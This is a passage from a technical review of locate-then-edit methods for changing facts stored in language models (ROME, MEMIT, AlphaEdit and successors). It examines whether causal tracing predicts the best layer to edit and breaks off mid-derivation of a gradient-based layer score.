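R holds the residuals, the gaps between what the matrix should return for each new key and what it returns now. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over the Wikipedia sample, multiplied by a constant λ, usually 15,000. A larger λ gives more weight to old behavior. In their tests, raising λ improved specificity and fluency but lowered efficacy and generalization, and the overall score was highest when λ was around 10,000.

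In the small example, MEMIT's formula gives a first row of about (1.22, 0.89) and leaves the second unchanged. The key (1, 1) then returns (2.11, 1) instead of (3, 1). For a single edit, the formula always yields ROME's update multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s is k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k\*. Here s is 1.25, so the output for the edited key moves 56 percent of the way to its target, and every other key is disturbed 56 percent as much as under ROME. Because the two updates differ only in scale, it is unsurprising that the methods perform alike on single facts. When Gupta and colleagues restricted both to one layer and edited 1,000 CounterFact facts one at a time, the overall scores were 89.6 for ROME and 89.5 for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, and 92.3 for both on GPT-J.

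MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. To choose them in GPT-J, Meng and colleagues traced 501 facts and repeated the severing test. Severing the MLPs cost the restored states most of their effect in the early layers, and the gap shrank after layer 8, so they took layers 3 to 8. The edit then proceeds as follows:

1. For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector z that, as the hidden state at layer 8, makes the model give the new answer.
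2. Layer 3's matrix changes so as to supply one sixth of the gap between the present state at layer 8 and z.
3. The model runs again, because the change at layer 3 alters the inputs to every later layer. Layer 4 supplies one fifth of the gap that remains, layer 5 one quarter, and so on.
4. Layer 8 supplies whatever is left.

If every layer delivered exactly its share, each would contribute a sixth of the total.

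With 10,000 true facts from zsRE written into GPT-J, the methods compare like this:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

By then, ROME had damaged the model so badly that the damage shows even on zsRE's weak test of specificity. On 10,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT reached 98.9 percent efficacy and 88.6 percent generalization, while specificity fell from 83.5 percent before editing to 73.7 percent. The edits took about seven and a half hours on one graphics card, mostly to find the vectors z one by one.

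### Why spread an edit over several layers?

The six layers seem mostly to provide room for more edits, and need not be the six places where GPT-J keeps its facts. Gupta and colleagues found evidence for this when they ran MEMIT's formula on one layer only and increased the number of simultaneous edits. A single layer was enough for up to 256 edits in Llama-2-7B, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. Beyond those numbers, spreading the edits over several layers helped in the two GPT models but not in Llama.

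Gupta and colleagues also combined ROME's requirement of an exact fit with MEMIT's batch editing in a method called EMMET, which performed about as well as MEMIT on batches of up to 10,000 edits. So the choice between an exact and an approximate fit matters less than one might expect from the derivations.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, argue that spreading the change across layers is itself harmful. They inserted each layer's share of the change into the running model, without editing any weights, and measured how much the new answer's probability rose. The last layer's share raised it by nearly 1, the first layer's by less than 0.1, and every other layer's by less than 0.7. This test is a little unfair to MEMIT, which is not designed to produce the new answer from a sixth of the change alone. Better evidence comes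 from testing their alternative, BLUE, which edits only the first and last layers of the band and computes a separate target for each. Adding BLUE to four existing editors improved performance by an average of 35.6 percent across 12 experiments on three models.

In the same experiment, a target optimized for a specific layer raised the new answer's probability by nearly 1 at every layer in the band. If that is typical, the trace can narrow the choice of layer to a band, and the optimization will succeed at any layer inside it.

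### What the trace supplied

| Ingredient of an edit | Source |
| --- | --- |
| Token position: the end of the subject's name | Trace |
| Module type: an MLP rather than attention | Trace, chiefly the severing test |
| Layer, or band of layers | Trace |
| Key | The model's own activations on the subject's name |
| Value | Gradient descent toward the desired answer |
| Protection of other facts | Key statistics from a text corpus |

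The first three ingredients determine where to write, and the last three determine what to write. No number from the trace enters the update formula. Editing a particular fact doesn't involve a trace either. ROME uses layer 18 for all 7,500 CounterFact records because that layer did well on average over 1,000 other prompts, even though traces of individual facts peak at different depths. Nobody could trace the new fact before the edit, because the model doesn't recall it yet.

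Even the first three rest partly on other evidence. The last subject token is the first position where an MLP has information from the whole name, so it would be a natural guess even without a trace. The decision to change only the MLP's second matrix comes from the view of MLPs as key-value memories. The trace measures a layer's output, so it can't be used to separate the effects of the two matrices.

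The corpus matters more than its place in the derivation suggests. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, note that in MEMIT and similar editors, a text sample affects the update only through C. Wikipedia contains little code or arithmetic, so a C estimated from it leaves the directions that matter for those skills almost unprotected. They instead let the model generate the sample, starting each text from one random token. After 20,000 edits to Qwen3-8B using this C, the model still solved 79.9 percent of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 10.9 percent when C came from Wikipedia. Both versions used the same editor, so the difference is due to the corpus alone.

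### AlphaEdit

ROME and MEMIT penalize changes to the matrix's outputs for old keys. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent these changes by confining the update to the null space of the old keys, the directions in which none of them has any component. Projecting the update Δ onto this space with P gives ΔPK₀ = 0, so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ and the matrix returns exactly the same output as before for every key in the sample.

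To build the projection P, Fang and colleagues decompose K₀K₀ᵀ into its eigenvectors, keep those with eigenvalues near zero, place them as columns in a matrix Û, and set P = ÛÛᵀ. The update for a new batch is then

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R\,K_1^{T}P\,(K_pK_p^{T}P + K_1K_1^{T}P + I)^{-1}$$

where K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method tries to leave alone as well, and I is the identity, which keeps the update from growing too large.

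The small example has no null space because its old keys point in both directions. If all of them had been (1, 0), the projection would allow changes only to the second column of W. Without the penalty on size, the edited matrix would then have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). It would map (1, 1) to (3, 1) and still map (1, 0) to (1, 0), so the output for the old keys would stay the same. The output for (0, 1) would change to (2, 1), but no old key pointed in that direction.

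Real keys point at least slightly in almost every direction, so Fang and colleagues count an eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero. This makes the protection close but not exact, and it covers only what the sample of 100,000 keys represents. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit reached 98.9 percent efficacy and 94.2 percent generalization, while MEMIT reached about 65 percent on both. Specificity was 67.9 percent, compared with 51.6 for MEMIT and 89.5 for the unedited model, so the edits still caused errors on about a fifth of the neighborhood prompts.

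Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same three scores on the original models. The advantage was less consistent on newer models, and the protection weakened after about 5,000 edits. They also note that the guarantee depends on the locating step. If that step picks the wrong token or module, the projection protects directions largely unrelated to the facts it was supposed to preserve.

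Fang and colleagues describe causal tracing as the first step of this kind of editing, but in their experiments they took the layers for two models from MEMIT's settings: 13 to 17 for GPT-2 XL and 3 to 8 for GPT-J. For Llama 3, they used layers 4 to 8. AlphaEdit thus relies on tracing second-hand, and its only contribution is the protection term.

### Editors since AlphaEdit

The same is true of most of its successors. BLUE uses the same band but skips its middle layers, and Li and colleagues still describe causal tracing as the way to find the band. Moir replaces C and keeps the layer choice of whichever editing method uses the replacement.

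Liu and colleagues work on edits that arrive one at a time. They first show that the main methods minimize one objective,

$$\lambda_1\,\lVert (W_0+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lambda_2\,\lVert (W_0+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\rVert^2$$

with different weights. Letting λ₁ grow without limit enforces the new facts exactly, as in ROME and EMMET. Letting λ₂ grow without limit enforces the old outputs, as in AlphaEdit. MEMIT lies in between.

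They then derive an update that, after each new fact, leaves the matrix the same as if all the facts so far had been edited in a single batch. The update keeps a running sum of the products kkᵀ and measures every residual against the original weights. Earlier sequential methods measure residuals against weights that previous edits have already changed, and their upper bounds on the size of the weights grow with the number of edits, while the new update's bound stays constant. After 10,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT's objective, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer for 91.3 percent of the edits, but for only 49.0 percent of the paraphrases. The equivalence to a batch edit is exact for one layer, or for several with independent targets, but not for MEMIT's usual scheme, in which each layer's change affects the next.

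They take their edit layers from earlier papers, not from a trace of the model being edited. For Qwen3-8B they use layers 4 to 8, the same as for Llama 3, but Choe and colleagues found that in the related Qwen 2.5 models the early attention layers matter as well as the MLPs.

*ALOE* (2026), which presents an editor built on low-rank operators, shows how much results still vary by model. In streams of up to 1,301 edits, ROME and MEMIT lost almost all efficacy on CounterFact in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B but remained effective in Qwen3-8B, though with lower locality. AlphaEdit was the strongest of the older methods, yet its locality on Llama-3.1-8B fell to between 0.33 and 0.58. ALOE kept locality above 0.98 and efficacy above 0.95 on all three models and all three benchmarks.

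*LOKI* (2026), another null-space editor, selects layers with its own algorithm instead of using the inherited bands. This algorithm can also be used with AlphaEdit, so the effect of changing only the layers can be tested. On zsRE with Llama 3 8B, the new layers made almost no difference to AlphaEdit's results for up to 100 edits, but improved them substantially at 1,000.

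## Does the trace predict the best layer to edit?

Causal traces averaged over many facts indicate a reasonable region of layers to edit in several models. But the trace for a single fact is almost useless for choosing where to edit that fact, at least in the models researchers have checked.

### Editing at every layer and token

Meng and colleagues tested their choice of where to edit by running ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. To edit at a different token, they took the key from that token instead of from the last token of the subject's name. The last subject token gave the best results, and both generalization and specificity peaked there in the middle layers. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, spread to other subjects, or both. Generalization was highest at layer 18, while restoring a single hidden state had its largest average effect at layer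 15. The trace of the MLPs restored ten layers at a time, so it is too coarse to resolve a gap of three layers.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presents the agreement between its tracing and editing results as confirmation that the traced MLPs store the facts. This agreement is weaker evidence about layers than it looks, because it comes from comparing two averaged curves from one model, each with a single peak. Two such peaks can fall close together by chance. They can also coincide for a reason unrelated to storage, since both restoring and editing should work best after attention has assembled the whole name at its last token and before later attention uses the result.

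### The same comparison, fact by fact

If a trace shows where a model stores a fact, editing layer 6 should work better for facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 than for facts with a small one. Testing this requires data on individual facts rather than averages, so Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They started with about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, roughly a third of that sample.

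For each fact and layer they computed two numbers. The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that returns when the clean outputs of five neighboring MLPs are back in place. A trace gives one such value per token, and they used the largest. The rewrite score measures the edit:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.95, the score is 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95. A score of 1 means the edit raised the probability to 1. CounterFact's usual efficacy score records only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, so it would miss most of the differences between edits that this comparison relies on.

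They ran ROME on each fact at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and at layer 6, the default for GPT-J. ROME and MEMIT normally edit this model somewhere in layers 4 to 9 (3 to 8 in MEMIT's numbering, which starts from zero). Many facts had their tracing peak elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

Some of that scatter comes from the restoration window. With ten-layer windows, the value plotted at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, but the value at layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, because there are no lower layers to restore. Peaks therefore cluster around layer 5, and they move down toward layer 1 as the window shrinks. The same happens at the top of the model. This effect can't explain peaks at layers 16 to 20, which are too far from either end.

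ROME edited facts successfully at layer 6 even when their tracing effects peaked far from it. Its average rewrite score there was 99 percent, and the correlation across facts between tracing effect and rewrite score at that layer was −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. When Hase and colleagues used the original paper's unscaled measures, the layer 6 correlation was −0.006, so the sensible reading is that tracing effect and rewrite score are unrelated, not that traced layers are worse places to edit.

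### What the regression measures

The same researchers also used regression to test how well an edit's layer, its tracing effect, or both together predict its success. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in edit scores that the predictions account for. If only the layer is known, the best prediction for an edit is the average score at that layer.

| What the prediction uses | R² for ROME's rewrite score |
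| --- | --- |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer | 94.7% |
| Both, with a separate trend for each layer | 94.8% |

Adding the trace improved the prediction by 0.1 percentage points. Predictions from the layer were off from the actual score by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.21 for predictions from the tracing effect.

Most of the 94.7 percent explained by the choice of layer comes from the difference between the last layer, layer 28, and all the others, so it doesn't show that success depends on a careful choice. ROME averaged above 96 percent at every layer tested except layer 28. The reported errors imply that scores over all edits had a standard deviation of about 0.32, which is possible only if edits at layer 28 scored close to zero. Those edits had to fail unless the prompt ended with the subject's name. No attention follows the last MLP, so its output at the name can't reach a later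 token, where the model gives its answer.

### Is there anything left to explain?

The data don't support the objection that, with scores this close to the ceiling, the remaining differences may have been too small for any measurement to predict. After accounting for the layer, 5.3 percent of the variation was left, and the trace explained only about a fiftieth of that. Hase and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the paraphrase and neighborhood scores, which have much more room to vary. The paraphrase score is the rewrite score on reworded prompts, and the neighborhood score measures how little the edit changed the answers for similar subjects.

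| ROME score | R² from layer | R² from layer and trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Paraphrase | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Neighborhood | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Average of the three | 62.0% | 62.9% |

For paraphrases, the layer leaves more than 70 percent of the variation unexplained, and the trace accounts for 2.4 percentage points of that. Even this may not help anyone choose a layer, because the regression can fit a trend in either direction, and for the average of the three scores the trend was somewhat negative at most layers.

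The ceiling does limit how much a better guide could achieve in practice. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* tried every layer for every fact, using R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. In GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, rewrite accuracy was 98.7 percent with the single best layer for all facts and 100 percent with the best layer for each fact, so a perfect fact-by-fact guide would have gained 1.3 points. On WikiBio, whose edits insert long biographical statements, such a guide would have raised accuracy more, from 82.6 to 89.0 percent in GPT-2 XL and from 85.4 to 93.0 percent in Gemma3-12B. These gains are upper limits because each fact's best layer was chosen after the results were known.

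### Four edits that resemble the trace more closely

A trace measures how a model recalls the old answer, while the usual edit inserts a new one. One might expect a closer connection between the two if the edit dealt with the old fact itself, so Hase and colleagues tried four such variants alongside the standard edit. Their editing methods were ROME, MEMIT spread over five layers, and fine-tuning with capped weight changes on either one layer or five. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the correct answer is Spain.

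| Edit | Aim | Most that the trace added to R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error injection (the standard edit) | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it would give if the name were noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" even more probable | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable although the name is noisy | 3.2 points |

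The results for erasure and amplification are the strongest evidence against the idea that the trace finds the weights to change. Both edits act on a fact the model already has. If a large tracing effect marked where that fact is stored, the fact should have been easier to weaken or strengthen there, but the size of the effect made almost no difference.

Fact forcing is the closest match to a trace, because both start from a noisy name and try to restore the right answer. At many layers, fine-tuning edits succeeded more often for facts with larger tracing effects. The tracing effect alone explained about 10 percent of the variation in success, but the layer number already accounted for around 7 of those 10 points. By comparing the variants, the researchers concluded that the noisy input was responsible for the link, because changing the target answer or lowering a probability instead of raising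 it had made little difference.

Fact forcing has little practical use, because nobody needs a model to recognize a garbled name. Even for this edit, always choosing an early-to-middle layer would work better than following the trace.

### Checks on the negative result

The result also held on zsRE, in GPT-2 XL, and with ten-layer restoration windows. It also held when the researchers used only the tracing effect at the last subject token, the position ROME edits. This check was needed because taking the largest value over all tokens mixes the early site with the late one.

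Restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient for the answer. A test of whether it is necessary didn't predict the success of edits either. For that test, Hase and colleagues set the clean MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero, five layers at a time, and measured how much the answer's probability fell.

The other check addresses the possibility that most facts are spread thinly over many layers, so an edit at almost any layer changes part of the stored fact and the exact layer hardly matters. The researchers therefore looked at 74 facts with concentrated traces, in which at most three layers besides the peak had at least half the peak's effect. For these facts, the trace added 0.2 points to the layer's 92.7 percent.

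### Why an edit can work far from the peak

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This is plausible because the new value ROME searches for only has to outweigh the old fact. ROME doesn't require the old fact to be stored at that layer, or the edit to remove it from anywhere else.

A single example from Benz and colleagues fits this account and shows what overriding would look like. Before any edit, they prompted GPT-2 XL with "Elon Musk was born in" and converted the state after each layer into a ranking of words. The first hint of South Africa entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" reached first place at layer 42. They then used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, and "Germany" was in first place by layer 24. The new answer took over the prediction long before the old one would have emerged, instead of following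 the same route through the layers. The trace for this fact peaked at layer 7, and editing there gave similar results.

The researchers who proposed the idea also see a problem with it. Rearranging a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly, so it should matter where information enters. ROME's optimizer may get around this problem because it computes a separate vector for each layer, suited to the layers after it. In GPT-J, it evidently finds a vector that works for layer 1 and another that works for layer 25.

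Meng and colleagues similarly conjecture that any middle-layer MLP could store a given fact equally well. If so, where a fact's trace peaks within the middle layers shouldn't affect editing, which is roughly what the GPT-J experiment found. That result fits their conjecture better than it fits their use of traces to choose a layer. But the conjecture doesn't predict successful edits at layers 1 and 25, which are outside the middle range.

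Hase and colleagues' other explanation is that tracing and editing concern different questions. This is surely true, but by itself it mostly restates the finding. Fact forcing gives the explanation some support, since an edit that more closely resembled a trace was also more strongly related to the trace. A gain of 3 points still leaves most of the gap unexplained, as the researchers acknowledge.

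Measurement noise could also be hiding a real correlation, but only if the noise is extreme. Rewording a fact can move the peak of its trace by several layers, and a measurement that unstable can't correlate strongly with anything. But with 652 facts, a correlation above about 0.08 would be distinguishable from chance, so noise would have to shrink a true correlation of 0.4 to a fifth of its size to hide it. If single traces are that noisy, they can't be used to choose which layer to edit.

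### How the average can help when single traces don't

The two sets of results don't contradict each other. Suppose a model has three layers worth considering, and that an edit's success depends only on the layer and is the same for every fact:

| | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing effect, fact A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Tracing effect, fact B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Tracing effect, fact C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
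| Average tracing effect | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Edit score, any fact | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The average trace ranks the layers correctly, and editing every fact at layer 15 gives the best possible result. Choosing the layer from each fact's own trace instead means editing fact B at layer 5, which lowers the edit score by 0.2. At any one layer, the tracing effect varies from fact to fact while the edit score stays the same, so the correlation that Hase and colleagues looked for is absent.

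Their regression could not have detected agreement between the averages. A prediction that uses the layer already accounts for everything that all edits at that layer have in common, including the layer's average tracing effect. The 0.1 points are what the trace adds beyond that average, so the figure is evidence against tracing each fact before editing it, but not against the sweep in GPT-2 XL.

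Whether the average trace finds the best region to edit depends on how edits are scored. For GPT-J, the trace led to the choice of layer 6, which had an excellent rewrite score, but so did nearly every other layer. Hase and colleagues also measured essence drift. They sampled text beginning "[subject] is a" from the original model and measured how much the edit lowered its probability. Later layers generally did better on this measure, the opposite of the trend for the other scores. Including it in the average flattened the curve across layers and moved its peak toward the middle of the model.

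### Newer models

Hase and colleagues tested two models of at most 6 billion parameters, making one edit at a time and using short English prompts about simple relations. They warn that larger models might behave differently. Later papers have mostly compared averages across layers, so they test the part of the claim that looked more promising.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* provides the most direct comparison. Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps, and every token can use information from both sides. The researchers moved a four-layer MEMIT edit through two such models, LLaDA and Dream, one layer at a time. They compared the success of the edits with the average trace using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the layers have the same order on both measures. The correlation was 0.98 for LLaDA and only 0.33 for Dream.

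In Dream, edits still worked at layers well past the point where the tracing effect had faded. A faulty trace is unlikely to be the cause, since a gradient-based score and a removal test both agreed with it almost perfectly (0.98 each). So the trace could correctly show where Dream recalls facts and still be a poor guide to where edits work. A low rank correlation is also less meaningful when edits work about equally well at many layers, because small differences then determine the ranking.

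The result for token position is stronger. In both models, edits worked best at the last subject token, were still fairly effective at the first, and were much less effective after the subject. In a model that reads in both directions, other tokens also have access to the whole name, so the last subject token is no longer the obvious choice. Even so, the trace again showed the largest effect there, and edits there again worked best.

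The researchers chose their final edit layers by trying them. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best four-layer window was layers 1 to 4. Kwon and colleagues traced the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 prompts, 58 of which were usable. The six neighboring layers with the largest total effect were 3 to 8, so the two ranges share only layers 3 and 4. Some of the difference may come from the model version, the window width, or the selection rule, which left out specificity in the editing experiment.

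*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* compares choosing the layer to edit by the average trace with choosing it at random. On zsRE, the average trace gave higher scores in all three models. Each score is a weighted average of several editing measures, and the random score is the mean for three randomly chosen layers.

| Model | Random layers | Layer from average trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 63.5 | 69.4 |
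| Llama-2-7B | 83.1 | 85.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 70.9 | 75.1 |

So the average trace contains some useful information. But three random layers are a small sample, and in Gemma3-12B they gave higher accuracy on rephrased prompts than the traced layer, 76.9 percent against 70.4. On WikiBio, the trace led to a clearly worse layer. In GPT-2 XL, rewrite accuracy was 68.9 percent at the traced layer and 82.6 percent at the best fixed layer, and the gap was larger in Gemma3-12B. Methods that choose the layer by gradients or by trial often do better than tracing.

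*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes an editor that uses trained networks to compute the weight change. On a multimodal version of Gemma3, editing traced layers gave results close to those from always editing the last three. The basic success rate was 95.2 percent with traced layers and 94.8 percent with the last three. Traced layers scored about 4 points higher on a fine-grained test of generalization and about 2 points lower on a fine-grained test of locality. This editor works in the last layers, but ROME does not work at GPT-J's last layer, so which layers are usable also depends on the editing method.

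### Toxic replies, where random layers did better

In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) applied tracing and editing to toxic text instead of facts. They collected about 1,300 harmless-looking prompts that tend to draw toxic replies from GPT-2 XL. A toxic reply has no subject or relation, so they added noise to the part of each prompt that a classifier rated most toxic, and traced the first token of the reply. The average effect was largest in the first six MLP layers.

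They then used MEMIT to edit several layers at once so that the model would give a canned refusal. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Layers edited | Toxic replies | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| Traced layers | 53.4% | 105.6 |
| Random layers | 28.6% | 106.1 |
| Random layers among the first 15 | 37.4% | 133.0 |

Editing random layers reduced toxicity far more than editing traced ones, with almost the same perplexity, but the model's text was often incoherent. In one sample, it kept repeating "provocative prompts", words from the canned refusal. Das and colleagues had GPT-3.5 grade the coherence of replies to about 100 prompts, and the replies scored 2.73 after edits to random layers and 3.29 after edits to traced layers. Part of the drop in toxicity probably comes from damage to the model, since repetitive text is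 rarely offensive.

Tracing looked better when the edit deleted the toxic reply, by lowering the probability of its first token, instead of replacing it. On the same small set of prompts, deletion at traced layers left 22.3 percent of replies toxic, with a perplexity of 102.4. Deletion at random early layers left 19.4 percent toxic, but perplexity was higher, at 125.9, and coherence was slightly lower. The traced layers were the better choice here for an editor who wants readable text.

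This result doesn't carry over easily to facts. In GPT-J, the trace was no more helpful for erasing a fact than for inserting a new answer, although that test compared individual facts, while Das and colleagues compared groups of layers. They also used only GPT-2 XL and didn't check whether the edits affected other prompts.

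## Choosing the edit layer in practice

Anyone applying an update formula first has to choose a layer or a band of layers. They can reuse the setting from earlier work, average the traces of a sample of facts, edit a held-out sample at every layer and keep the best layer, or rank the layers by a gradient score. The table shows roughly how much compute each option takes for one-layer edits to GPT-2 XL with 100 sample facts.

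| Way of choosing | Work for 100 facts and 48 layers | Signs of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inherited default | None | Edits hold for the original wording but not for paraphrases, or a distant layer does clearly better |
| Average trace, last subject token only | 4,800 restored runs per noise draw | Few usable facts, average fractional effects above 1, or a long flat peak |
| Trial of every layer | 4,800 edits, or nearly three hours at two seconds each | The winner changes when the sample changes, or it wins only on specificity |
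| Gradient score | 200 backward passes | The top layer changes with the rule for discarding outliers |

The trial costs more than the table suggests, because someone also has to test every edit and collect key statistics at all 48 layers.

### Inherited defaults

Using the default layer from earlier work takes no extra work, and it is reasonable when the model, the editing method and the kind of fact are the same. Often at least one of them differs. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) used ROME to change GPT-2 XL's moral judgments, for example so that it would associate cheating on an exam with creativity instead of dishonesty. They kept the default layer from EasyEdit, a popular editing library, and ran no trace. The traces behind ROME used named subjects such as the Space Needle, and *CounterMoral* doesn't test whether the same layer suits actions such as cheating on an exam.

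For newer models, default edit layers can differ completely between papers. Liu and colleagues' inherited band for Qwen3-8B was layers 4 to 8, while Kwon and colleagues traced the same model and edited layers 12 to 17. The two papers use different tests, so their results don't show which band is better.

Even closely related models can differ in which layers are best to edit. Dream, a masked diffusion model, started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and has the same number of layers. Yet when *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested every window of four neighboring layers, layers 7 to 10 worked best for Qwen2.5 and layers 4 to 7 for Dream. The paper concludes that defaults from earlier work did not transfer reliably across the models it tested.

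Some papers number layers from zero and others from one, so a layer number copied from a paper can be off by one.

### Average traces

Kwon and colleagues used a typical method to turn traces into a band of layers. They picked the six consecutive layers with the largest total fractional effect at the last subject token, using only prompts for which noise lowered the answer's probability by more than 0.01. This gave layers 3 to 8 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 9 to 14 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, and 12 to 17 for Qwen3-8B.

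The Qwen3 result shows how such a trace can go wrong. Only 41 of the 100 prompts were usable, and the average effect at layer 14 was 1.11, which would mean restoration brought back more than the noise had removed. The likely cause is the low threshold. Suppose noise lowers an answer's probability from 0.030 to 0.015, and restoring a state raises it to 0.060. That fact passes the threshold with a fractional effect of 3, and a few such facts can dominate the average of 41.

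In the base version of Qwen3-8B, before instruction tuning, the trace peaked at layer 8 instead of 14. The same rule would have selected layers 6 to 11, which don't overlap with the tuned model's band of 12 to 17. The curves differ less than the bands do. Layer 14 had the third-largest effect in the base model, and layer 8 had an effect of 0.81 in the tuned model. When a curve is this flat, a small change in the data can move the selected band by six layers.

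In runtime tests on GPT-2 XL, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* found that tracing sometimes took about as long as editing at every layer, especially on WikiBio's long texts. Restricting the trace to the last subject token saves most of that time.

### Trying every layer

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* calls a layer golden if editing every fact at that layer works about as well overall as editing each fact at its own best layer. The researchers looked for such layers in GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma3-12B on five datasets, using R-ROME. Their main measure was rewrite accuracy, the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly.

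The best fixed layer exceeded 95 percent in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The clear exceptions were GPT-2 XL and Gemma3-12B on WikiBio, although Llama-2-7B reached 99.1 percent on that dataset. In six combinations, the fixed layer did not differ significantly from the best layer for each fact. In most of the others, the gap was about two points or less, which is detectable with around a thousand facts but hardly matters in practice.

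These figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because the researchers picked the fixed layer on the same facts they used to score it. A more realistic test is to pick the layer on a tenth of the data, usually about 100 facts, and score it on the rest. This lowered rewrite accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points. The largest loss was 4.4 points, for Gemma3-12B on zsRE, where the layer picked on the small sample was 27 and the best layer was 18. For Llama-2-7B on WikiCounterfact, the layer picked was 3 instead of 12, but accuracy fell by just 0.3 points, so many layers are evidently almost equally good there.

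That flatness affects how to read the paper's conclusion that golden layers depend on the model and hardly on the data. In GPT-2 XL, the best layer was between 15 and 19 on all five datasets, but it ranged from 4 to 19 in Llama-2-7B and from 13 to 35 in Gemma3-12B. So the best layer changes with the data, but using another dataset's best layer usually does little harm. On average, it lowered rewrite accuracy by 1.8 points.

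The rule fails again on WikiBio. Layers chosen on CounterFact's short answers reached 84.0 percent on WikiBio in Llama-2-7B and 68.1 percent in Gemma3-12B, compared with 98.4 and 85.2 percent for layers chosen on WikiBio. The trial should therefore use long statements if the planned edits will insert them.

### The best layer for which measure?

A trial also requires deciding what "best" means. These are the best layers on CounterFact, numbered from zero:

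| Measure | GPT-2 XL | Llama-2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite accuracy | 18 | 4 | 35 |
| Accuracy on paraphrases | 18 | 15 | 40 |
| Locality | 47 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of the measures | 16 | 3 | 11 |

Edits to GPT-2 XL's last layer had the best locality, leaving 99.7 percent of the outputs on other subjects unchanged. This is a poor reason to edit there, because a last-layer change at the subject's name can't affect the answer, and an edit with no effect also leaves other outputs unchanged.

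For this reason, the work on masked diffusion models left specificity out of its selection rule. It edited 500 held-out CounterFact facts in every four-layer window, ranked the windows by efficacy and by generalization, and chose the one with the best combined rank. It reports that the windows with the highest specificity tended to be those where edits were too weak. But ignoring specificity is risky, because a layer can rank first by spreading the new answer to every similar subject. A safer rule is to discard the layers where edits often fail, then compare specificity among the rest.

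Sample size limits how finely a trial can distinguish layers. A smaller trial on LLaDA-1.5, another masked diffusion model, used 100 facts and five windows. Four of the windows had an efficacy of 94 or 95 percent. The chosen window, layers 4 to 7, scored 59 percent on generalization, compared with 57 percent for layers 2 to 5. With 100 facts, a success rate of 95 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, and the error is larger for a rate near 59 percent. The trial ruled out the earliest layers, but it didn't establish that layers 4 to 7 are better than layers 2 to 5.

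### The gradient score

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* proposes a cheaper way to find a good layer, called layer gradient analysis. It requires no edits. For each sample fact, the researchers compute the model's loss on the old answer and its loss on the new one, where a lower loss means a more probable answer. They then take the gradient of each loss with respect to the weights of layer L. If g is the gradient for the old answer and g′ the gradient for the new one, the layer's score is their inner product, summed over the sample facts:

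$$\phi_L = \sum_i g_{L,i}^{T}\, g'_{L,i}$$

The score is high when the layer's weights strongly affect both answers and the two gradients point in similar directions. Suppose layer A has g = (3, 1) and g′ = (2, 2), and layer B has g = (4, 0) and g′ = (0, 4). The scores are 8 and 0, so the method selects layer A, even though the new answer's gradient is longer in layer B.

The researchers justify the score as follows:

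1. A small change Δ to a layer's weights changes the new answer's loss by about g′ᵀΔ.
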